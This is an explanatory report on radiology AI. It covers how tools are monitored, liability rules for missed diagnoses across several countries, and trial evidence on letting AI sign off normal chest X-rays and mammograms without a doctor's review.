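In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 37% of radiology departments using AI reported extra work. Monitoring probably accounts for some of it, although the figure does not separate monitoring from other tasks, such as checking each result. The College's guidance calls for more frequent audits of high-risk tools and lighter checks of others, so that monitoring does not cancel out the time that AI saves. It suggests smaller manual audits for hospitals without software that can search reports automatically.

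American practices pay between $1,500 and $12,500 to take part in Assess-AI, depending on how many radiologists and imaging sites they have. New members of the College's registries also pay a one-off $500 fee. Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to go into launching a tool and into later changes, such as a scanner upgrade, and say the registry's dashboards reduce manual auditing over time. They give no figures for the hours saved, and two of the three work for the College, which runs the service.

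The Royal College of Radiologists has proposed a single national monitoring system for the UK. Its existing registry records which hospitals use which tools, and a system that also collected results could gather enough cases much sooner. If 25 hospitals each contributed 200 scans a week, they would reach 5,000 scans in one week, rather than the 25 weeks one hospital would need. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, proposes similar monitoring on a larger scale, with the planned European Health Data Space as a possible long-term source of data.

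A national system would be best at catching faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad software update, but it could easily miss a fault at just one. If a tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% at one of the 25 hospitals because of a new scanner, the average across all 25 would fall only to 88.8%. To catch this, the system would have to report each hospital's results separately. The affected hospital would again have to wait months for enough cases, unless it noticed the new scanner and retested the tool.

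## Who answers for a wrong output?

A man has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. It shows a small cancer, partly hidden behind his collarbone, but the radiologist reports that his lungs are clear. Fourteen months later he coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows that the cancer has spread.

The department uses a detection tool, so the miss could have happened in two ways. The tool may have cleared the X-ray and the radiologist agreed. Or the tool may have flagged the cancer and the radiologist overrode it, mistaking the marked spot for the end of the first rib. Either case could lead to three separate proceedings.

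| | Who brings it | Against whom | What it decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | Licensing body, usually after a complaint | The doctor | Whether she met professional standards | Warning, restrictions or loss of licence |
| Negligence | Patient | The doctor or the hospital | Whether poor care caused the harm | Compensation |
| Product liability | Patient | Usually the manufacturer | Whether a defective product caused the harm | Compensation |

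A hospital may have to compensate the man even if the licensing body sees no reason to restrict the radiologist's practice, and a manufacturer may owe nothing for a tool that gave the wrong answer.

### Professional discipline

The licensing bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Under those rules, a doctor answers for her clinical decisions even if software suggested them.

Ahpra registers Australian health professionals, and its guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, requires them to apply human judgement to any AI output. This applies even if the device regulator has approved the tool, so a radiologist who agreed with a wrong all-clear could not rely on the approval as a defence. Ahpra also expects practitioners to hold suitable insurance and to ask their insurer if unsure whether it covers their AI tools.

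The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is slightly less strict. Doctors should check the accuracy of an output "as far as is reasonably practicable". A radiologist can practicably read the X-ray herself, but she cannot work out why a neural network cleared it. She must explicitly tell the patient about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions, and obtain consent if the AI plays a significant role in the diagnosis. The Council says New Zealand's disciplinary tribunal measures doctors against these standards.

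In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with a tool. The people who created, tested or updated the tool, whether developers, employers or doctors, remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. However, the Council regulates individual professionals, so it cannot discipline a software company that tested its product badly.

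The most detailed rules come from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the American licensing bodies. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. FSMB expects them to have a reason whether they follow or reject a recommendation. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

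If the tool had cleared the man's X-ray, the radiologist would need a better explanation than "the software found nothing." It would help if she could show that she had examined the whole image, including the area behind the collarbones. If she had overridden a flag, the FSMB would expect her to note her reasons, for example that the mark matched the end of the first rib and looked the same on an earlier X-ray. New Zealand asks for such a note only when the override has significant implications for the patient, as dismissing a possible cancer surely does.

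The FSMB does not want boards to ban tools whose reasoning is hidden. A doctor who uses one does not have to explain each step of its calculation, but she should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. This is a lot to ask of a radiologist whose tool returns only a box on an image, because she can probably explain what she saw in the box much better than why the tool drew it.

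*Artificial Intelligence: An Emerging Challenge for State Medical Boards*, an editorial for the American medical boards, expects them to investigate the data and the program as well as the physician's role when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis. A board could find the program mainly at fault but would have no power over its maker.

Few complaints have reached the regulators so far. HSJ (2026) reported that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the eight from 2025 at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The figures cover all specialties and don't measure the number of patients harmed by AI errors, since a patient may never learn that an AI tool was involved.

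### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the man must show that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that her work fell below the required standard, and that this caused him harm. The duty is rarely in dispute. In English courts, her work meets the standard if a responsible body of radiologists would have accepted it and their view is logically defensible. American courts generally compare her with a reasonably careful radiologist. In both countries, expert witnesses usually look at the X-ray and say whether they think she should have seen the cancer.

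The tool clearing the X-ray does not lower that standard. A radiologist who missed an obvious cancer was careless even if the tool missed it too. If the cancer was faint, her lawyers might use the tool's miss as evidence that the cancer was hard to see, but this is weak evidence because software can miss things that are obvious to a person.

If the tool flagged the cancer, it is harder for the radiologist to argue that nobody could have noticed it. Her best reply may be that most flags are wrong. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of patients, only about 15% of flags were correct. A careful radiologist would override most flags, so the court should look at why she dismissed this one.

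The claim can fail on causation even if she was careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, so the outcome for the man with the missed lung cancer might depend on where he sues.

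The hospital can also be negligent, for example by running the tool on a type of scanner the manufacturer had excluded or by ignoring a warning about missed nodules. In its practice parameter, the American College of Radiology makes the governance group responsible for ensuring that users apply a tool appropriately, and states that practices and their qualified end-users both bear responsibility and liability for care that involves AI. The parameter cannot impose liability by itself, but a patient's lawyer could cite it against a practice that blamed only the radiologist.

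#### How mock jurors judge radiologists

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI might affect an American jury. In the study, 1,334 adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The descriptions varied at random in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants were told its error rate. Participants then sided with either the patient or the radiologist.

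| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag than when she agreed with a wrong all-clear, by about 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. When she agreed with the wrong all-clear, they sided with the patient slightly less often than when she worked without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

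Information about the tool's errors helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case was smaller and could be due to chance. Good hospital records of a tool's false alarms may therefore also help radiologists defend themselves.

In a later experiment by the same group, participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, with the AI result, compared with about 53% if she read it both before and after seeing the result. Reading the scan before seeing the AI result, which the Royal College of Radiologists recommends for trainees, might therefore have a legal benefit as well as a clinical one.

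The participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court. They are more useful for comparing one situation with another. They also have little relevance to England, where a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

If radiologists expect to be punished for an override that turns out to be wrong, they may follow up flags they don't believe, as some in the Munich aneurysm study said they would. In the example of 10,000 scans, a department that followed up every flag would send 495 healthy patients for more tests to avoid dismissing any of the 90 correct flags.

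#### Decided cases

No reported judgment appears to have addressed a radiologist who followed or overrode an AI tool yet. The closest American cases involve other medical software. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) identified 51 court decisions about patients allegedly injured by software, but few concerned AI. Many negligence claims also settle before trial, so a dispute over AI could end without setting a precedent.

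### Product liability

Product liability concerns the tool rather than the doctor's conduct. In the EU, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A wrong answer alone does not prove a defect. If a manufacturer honestly advertises 90% sensitivity, doctors should expect its tool to miss one cancer in ten. The man would have a stronger case if the tool had found only 70 of 100 confirmed cancers at his hospital, a shortfall too large to be explained by chance. The hospital's monitoring may be the best source of that evidence.

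The claimant also has to show that a correct flag would have changed the outcome. The manufacturer could reply that the radiologist should have seen the cancer anyway, or that she might have ignored the flag. If the tool flagged the cancer, he has little basis for a claim against the manufacturer, unless a display fault hid the mark or the tool raised far more false alarms than the manufacturer had disclosed.

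A new EU Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it changes several things that matter here:

- Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server.
- The manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, if the update was under its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
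- A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.
- A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

The last rule matters most for supervised AI. If a defective tool marked the man's X-ray as normal and the radiologist carelessly accepted the result, the manufacturer could not reduce his compensation by blaming her, though it could later try to recover part of the money from her or the hospital.

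The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the main law on defective products dates from 1987 and may not cover standalone software. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Courts there often treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary", so a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A warning in the instructions about cancers behind the collarbone could therefore help the manufacturer defend itself against a claim, but count as evidence against the radiologist.

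### Laws on oversight and disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not itself entitle a patient to compensation. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night-shift radiologist who noticed that a tool was failing but had no authority to switch it off would not qualify.

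The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. After that, they could also affect compensation, because the Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered. For example, a court might presume that a tool is defective if it did not let doctors override its output.

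The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many missed cancers. The man learned of his after fourteen months. If the hospital had deleted the logs by then, it might be unable to show whether the tool had cleared or flagged his X-ray. That information could decide whether his better claim is against the manufacturer or the hospital. It would be sensible to keep the tool's output for as long as the image.

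American states have taken a narrower approach. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review all the records it creates. They must also tell patients that they use it. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics that send patients clinical information written by generative AI to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A clinic that used a model to put reports into plain language could avoid the disclaimer by having a doctor check them.

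The Pennsylvania House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in patient care and insurance reviews that emphasises transparency and physician oversight, according to the American College of Radiology.

Breaking a disclosure law could give a licensing board a simpler case against a radiologist than one about her judgement. It would not prove that she misread an X-ray, since telling the patient about the software would not have revealed the cancer.

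### Proposals to share liability

Uncertainty about liability may delay the adoption of useful tools. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members of Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed this uncertainty was a significant blocker.

In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists called for a national deliberation on the subject, led by the Commission and involving industry, regulators, hospitals, clinicians and patients. It listed three models that others had proposed:

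| Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and the hospital trust or health board | When they share liability for a tool |
| Manufacturer and government | When they share liability for a tool |
| Manufacturer alone | When a tool works autonomously |

The radiologist would not pay compensation under any of these models, although some of the College's members believe that the clinician will always bear some responsibility. In England, the hospital trust is already normally the defendant when its staff are negligent, and a national scheme pays the compensation. The main change would be that the manufacturer also contributed, perhaps without the patient having to prove a defect.

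The College also wants the deliberation to cover liability for *not* using AI. If most hospitals used a tool that found cancers radiologists often missed, a patient at a hospital without it might argue that his care was substandard. A radiologist could then face criticism for overriding the tool, agreeing with it or working without it.

The Royal Australasian College of Physicians' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) proposes dividing the risk among clinicians, employers, developers and vendors. Each party's share would depend on how much it contributed to the error and on whether the tool assisted the doctor or worked autonomously. Liability would fall on those best placed to know about a risk and prevent it, and doctors would not be liable for safety problems they had no reason to know about. Until binding laws establish such arrangements, the College expects courts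 to hold physicians accountable.

In the case of the missed cancer, this principle would protect the radiologist if the vendor had updated the tool without telling anyone and the update made it miss more nodules, but not if the hospital had warned her last month. Some cases would still be hard, for example if she had received the warning among forty other notices and never opened it.

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), from the British regulator MHRA, summarises 761 responses from patients, professionals, companies and others. There was strong agreement that accountability should not rest with one person or institution, but respondents disagreed about who should be liable for harm. Some chose the professional, some the healthcare provider and others the manufacturer. Several wanted liability to fall on whoever has control. The respondents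 volunteered their views, so they may not represent the public or the professions.

In September, the Commission recommended that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct responsibilities, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also recommended that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals set out which risks each will control, and asked the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress. The recommendations clarify who should do what, but by themselves they don't settle who would pay the man with the missed cancer. The MHRA says a cross-government response will follow.

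Other countries are at a similar stage. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), by the National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, compares the three countries' liability rules and discusses a "liability sandbox", presumably a way to try out new rules on a limited scale.

### Does the doctor take the blame for the machine?

Critics object that supervision makes the doctor a convenient person to blame. The doctor did not design the tool, usually did not choose it and cannot inspect how it produced its output, but still signs the report. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

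MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, argues in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that AI should not transfer new risks to the doctors who use it.

The objection is stronger because wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But if the man sues, the expert witnesses may well look at his X-ray without seeing the tool's all-clear, and they would then be judging the radiologist on an easier task than the one she faced. A court could reduce this unfairness by asking some experts to read the X-ray among many others, with the tool's output visible as it was to her.

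One reply is that the radiologist can inspect the X-ray herself, so she does not need to inspect the tool. This is convincing when she has time to read the whole image, and it explains why the American College of Radiology wants users who could do the work without AI. It is less convincing for a long summary of a patient's record, which she seldom has time to check in full.

It also fails if the hospital has taken away the time she needs. Suppose a department buys a detection tool and raises the expected pace from 20 X-rays an hour to 30, which cuts the time for each from three minutes to two. The hospital gets more X-rays read, while the radiologist takes more risk with every report. If she alone answered for the misses, the hospital would have little reason to lower the pace. This is a good reason to hold the hospital liable for the pace it sets, and it fits the Australasian physicians'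 principle of putting liability on whoever can best prevent the harm.

Current rules don't make the doctor solely responsible. The General Medical Council expects developers and employers to answer for their own part, RANZCR holds the practice responsible for choosing and monitoring tools, and an English hospital trust or an American malpractice insurer will usually pay the compensation. But an investigation can still take years and harm a doctor's reputation even if it clears her, and the licensing body can discipline her but not the company that made the tool.

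Contracts can also undo some of this sharing. A vendor may ask a hospital to accept liability for all clinical use of its product, arguing that a doctor reviews every output. The hospital's lawyers should resist such a clause if the vendor controls the updates and won't disclose how the tool performed in testing. Under the new EU directive, a patient could still claim against the manufacturer despite such a clause, but it could determine who finally pays.

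Defenders of the current arrangement also point out that patients want someone to answer for their care. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, listed clear accountability among the things patients said they needed to trust AI. A doctor who knows she will have to explain her decision may also check more carefully. That incentive helps only with errors she could realistically catch. It would be reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for failing to look behind the collarbone, but not for an unannounced software update that made the tool miss cancers there.

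## Can any task be left to AI without a doctor's review?

AI comes closest to working without a doctor when it decides that a scan is normal. British guidance says a clinician should review every AI contour in radiotherapy, so the dispute is mostly about imaging, especially the many chest X-rays and mammograms that show nothing wrong. Researchers have measured how many of these a tool could clear, and how often it would clear a patient with a serious disease.

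### Signing off normal chest X-rays

A tool that signs off normal X-rays scores each image for how likely it is to be abnormal, and reports it as normal only if the score is below a threshold. It doesn't have to diagnose anything. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, a detection tool might flag anything above 50, while a tool that works alone might clear only images that score below 3. It would leave the rest to a radiologist, including most of the normal X-rays. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed abnormalities but leaves more X-rays for the radiologist to read.

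In 2023, Plesner and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, ChestLink, on X-rays from 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region. Radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays to be normal. The tool cleared 120 of those, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The share was low partly because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. Among outpatients, the share was 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

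The tool's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, nearly 27 points higher than that of the radiologists' reports (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*). Some of that gap may consist of minor changes that the radiologists saw but chose not to report. At that sensitivity, the tool would have cleared about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and Plesner told Health Imaging that he and his colleagues found no major mistakes. However, the tool cleared only about 130 X-rays in total. Even if it made a serious mistake on one in every 100 X-rays it cleared, there would be about a one in four chance of finding none among 130.

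Plesner's group then studied how serious the errors were, using X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. The AI tool often made fewer critical misses than the radiologists, but at 95.4% sensitivity it still missed over 1%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*.

Two British studies are much larger. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes one, which compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports. The tool cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had called normal. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had called abnormal, and 15 of those errors were clinically significant.

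In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, in shadow mode for a year at five NHS hospital sites. The tool cleared 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays and flagged the rest, but radiologists reported 43% of the flagged X-rays as normal. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

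| Tool and place | X-rays | Share cleared | Significant misses per 10,000 X-rays | Significant misses per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Copenhagen (2023) | 1,529 | 8% | None found | None found |
| ChestLink, Britain | 82,761 | 12% | 2 | 15 |
| Annalise, Britain | 63,083 | 20% | 5 | 25 |

The last column matters most to a patient whose X-ray no doctor will read. In the Annalise trial, such a patient had about a one in 400 risk of a significant miss. The British figures exclude any findings that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

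The best argument for letting the tool sign off these X-rays is that a radiologist would achieve little by checking them. If 25 of 10,000 cleared X-rays contain a significant finding, she needs 333 hours to read them all at two minutes each. If she catches 60% of the findings the tool missed, she helps 15 patients, or one for every 22 hours of reading. She will also call some normal X-rays abnormal, and if she does this more than about 15 times, she adds more errors than she removes. In the same time, she could read 10,000 X-rays that the tool did not clear, where disease is far more common.

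The calculation has weak points. It counts a false alarm and a missed lung cancer as equal errors, and the rate of 25 per 10,000 may not hold at a hospital with different scanners or patients.

As a more cautious option, Storey and colleagues propose moving the cleared X-rays down the reading list. That saves no reading time, but a radiologist could still find the misses later. RSNA's account of the first Danish study also suggests that the next step should be a larger trial in which radiologists still review the tool's reports.

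Writing a full report on an abnormal X-ray is harder to automate. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which AI reports were about as acceptable as radiologists' reports by the usual standard, but more likely to need revision. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace their own.

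ChestLink has had the CE mark since March 2022, so its manufacturer, Oxipit, can sell it in Europe for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The mark does not show how many hospitals use it that way. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a few autonomous tools had approval, and only in a limited number of markets.

### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so AI could replace one of them and still leave a human reader. That isn't possible for a chest X-ray that only one radiologist would have read. The main mammography trials differ in how much human reading they removed.

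| Trial | What AI replaced | Did a radiologist see every mammogram? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One of two readers, for lower-risk mammograms | Yes | More cancers found, with no loss of specificity |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Nobody, as AI was an extra reader | Yes | AI with one radiologist was on a par with two radiologists |
| AITIC, Spain | Both readers, for low-risk mammograms | Yes, because standard reading continued in parallel | More cancers found, but more women recalled |
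| NHS trial, UK | One of two readers, for most mammograms | Yes, as planned | None yet |

No woman in these trials has depended on AI alone. AITIC tested a strategy in which no human reviewed low-risk mammograms, but two radiologists also read those mammograms in the usual way.

#### MASAI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomised 105,934 women. The AI tool scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, with the tool's marks to help them.

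The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. There were 15.5 per 10,000 women with AI and 17.6 without. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Under the trial's protocol, an increase of up to 20% was acceptable, so the result supports the claim that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

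Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. This is strong evidence for replacing a second reader with this tool in a programme like Sweden's, but it is not evidence for removing the first reader. The first author said the results do not support replacing health professionals, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

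ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, comes closer to answering that question. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the AI tool could send a mammogram to the consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers. AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. However, the AI worked alone only in the initial reading, and doctors at the consensus meeting still discussed the mammograms it selected.

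#### AITIC

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) used the AI tool Transpara to give each of 31,301 mammograms in Córdoba a risk score from 1 to 10. The AI strategy treated mammograms scoring 1 to 7 as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed results:

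| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut reading by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers, but it recalled about 70 more women per 10,000, which was more than the trial's standard allowed. The recall rate rose with ordinary digital mammography but was stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional image.

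Standard reading found 11 cancers among the 19,917 mammograms that the tool cleared, or 5.5 per 10,000 cleared mammograms and 3.5 per 10,000 women screened. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the company that makes Transpara, compares these 11 with the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. This comparison favors the tool, because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, including the 11 with low scores. That is still fewer than half of the 54 that standard reading missed.

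The trial also combined two changes that a screening programme could make separately. Radiologists read some mammograms with AI support and left the others unread. The extra cancers came from the mammograms read with AI support. Leaving the others unread saved time but missed 11 cancers, so a programme that used AI support and kept double reading for everyone would have found up to 239 cancers.

Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 readings. Only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer in 10 of the cases, so a single reader would have found about six on average, or one in roughly every 3,300 readings. Some programmes with too few radiologists might reasonably decide that their radiologists' time would do more good elsewhere.

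The trial cannot show how many interval cancers would follow if nobody read the low-risk mammograms, because every woman also had standard reading. The count of 11 also excludes cancers that both strategies missed. Elías-Cabot and colleagues said that programmes would need automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance before adopting such a strategy, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Image quality matters because a tumour at the edge of a badly positioned mammogram may not appear, and no radiologist would see the image and ask for another.

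#### Use in screening programmes

Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The NHS began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will test whether one specialist with AI support can review most mammograms, instead of two specialists. Peter Johnson, the NHS's clinical director for cancer, promised in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

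One company, Vara, may already have permission for its AI to report normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, wrote that Vara gained European certification for this in September, covering 32 countries. The article is a brief item on a technology news site, so it is weak evidence of what the certificate allows. A certificate also does not change a screening programme's own rules. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of AI in that programme.

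### The societies' objections

In 2020, the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA not to create an approval route for autonomous AI yet. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and scan settings vary too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure that a tool would keep working over time. They wanted autonomous tools to be as safe as the doctors they replaced, including when a scan showed something nobody was looking for. They also wanted the FDA to wait until supervised tools were in wide use and had a documented safety record.

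In their letter, the two societies suggested that autonomous use start with software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease in scans done for another reason. If a man has a CT scan after a car crash, for example, the software could detect signs of osteoporosis and alert his family doctor. This is a safer place to start than normal chest X-rays because a radiologist still reads the scan for injuries. If the software misses the osteoporosis, the man is usually no worse off than if it had not been used. But a tool that wrongly signs off a chest X-ray as normal can end the search for a disease the patient has.

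Some of the objections are weaker than they were in 2020, since researchers have now tested tools on tens of thousands of X-rays from several hospitals, but the concern about performance over time is as strong as ever. The American College of Radiology's 2026 parameter still directs AI output through a qualified end-user. In December, the College launched an accreditation programme that will assess how facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Accreditation could provide some of the oversight that the letter found missing, but it doesn't permit facilities to leave scans unread.

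RSNA also endorsed the five-society statement, in which Brady and colleagues set conditions for autonomous AI:

- The tool must meet strict performance standards, with thorough and continuing tests.
- The hospital must understand how the tool fails, because a vendor's accuracy figures may not hold there.
- Staff must be able to recognise a failure and switch the tool off quickly.
- People must be able to see and trace the actions the tool takes.
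- Robust continuous monitoring must be in place before the tool goes live.

Brady and colleagues also suspect that humans will have to help supervise these decisions for some time, even when the decision is only that a scan is normal or unchanged. A normal report can have large consequences, since it may lead a family doctor to stop investigating a cough or an oncologist to continue a treatment.

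In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists said autonomous AI was currently neither permissible nor well supported by evidence. Unlike RANZCR, it was open to accepting such use later, and it noted that researchers were exploring the idea in large British trials.

### What regulators allow

More than one rule determines whether a hospital may leave a scan to AI alone. A device regulator can approve a tool for autonomous use while another law, or the screening programme, still requires a person to read the scan.

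In Europe, a CE mark can cover autonomous use, as it does for ChestLink, but each mark applies to a particular intended use. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its European certificate nor its FDA clearance covers autonomous use of Transpara. A hospital that copied the Spanish trial's AI strategy without the parallel reading would therefore be using Transpara outside its intended use, despite the trial's good results.

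The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, which was open for comment until 19 October 2026, also raises questions about agentic systems, meaning AI that can carry out several steps by itself. The paper does not authorise any tool to work alone.

Radiation-protection law may be another obstacle. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation safety requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. British regulations require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. The evaluator doesn't have to be a radiologist, and some hospitals let orthopaedic surgeons evaluate X-rays in the fracture clinic. But the duty appears to fall on a person, which is hard to reconcile with an AI report that nobody has checked. This may be part of what the Royal College of Radiologists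 meant by "permissible", although it named no law. These rules would not apply to MRI or ultrasound.

### When no radiologist is available

A careful radiologist can be the wrong comparison for AI if the patient would wait weeks for a radiologist's report or never get one. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous AI could provide diagnostic information where there are no skilled radiologists, though without a person's judgement. They call the balance between access and quality a difficult ethical question.

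A tool that only clears normal X-rays would do little for a clinic with no radiologist. If it performed as it did in the Annalise trial, it would clear 200 of every 1,000 X-rays and leave 800 that nobody could read. The clinic needs a tool that also identifies disease, and some way to act on the result. Clearing normal X-rays is more useful to a department with too few radiologists, because it frees about a fifth of the time they spend on chest X-rays.

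Tuberculosis screening is the best-known example. In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended that screening programmes could use software in place of human readers to look for signs of tuberculosis on the chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. A positive result leads to a laboratory test, so the software does not make the diagnosis. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary sputum test, but a person the software wrongly clears may infect other people.

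A slow human reading can still be useful after a fast AI one. Suppose 100 patients have a serious abnormality on their X-rays. An AI tool finds 85 of them the same day, while a radiologist in another city would find 90 but take six weeks. If the clinic acts on the AI result at once and still sends the X-rays to the radiologist, 85 patients get prompt care and the radiologist can find some of the other 15 later. The clinic should call the AI result provisional, so that nurses still refer patients who get worse after a clear result.

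Using AI because specialists are scarce can also prolong the shortage. Brady and colleagues worry that health services with AI may spend less on training and keeping specialists. If a district hospital buys a tool because it cannot recruit a radiologist, its managers may stop advertising the job. The hospital would then have nobody who could tell whether the tool was getting worse. A sensible condition would be to make a named radiologist elsewhere responsible for checking a sample of the results.

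Wealthier countries should be more careful with this argument because they have other options. A hospital can send X-rays to an outside reporting company or train more radiographers to report them, although both cost money and take time to arrange. A backlog is a good reason to try AI triage, but the case for leaving scans without a doctor's review depends on how long patients would otherwise wait.

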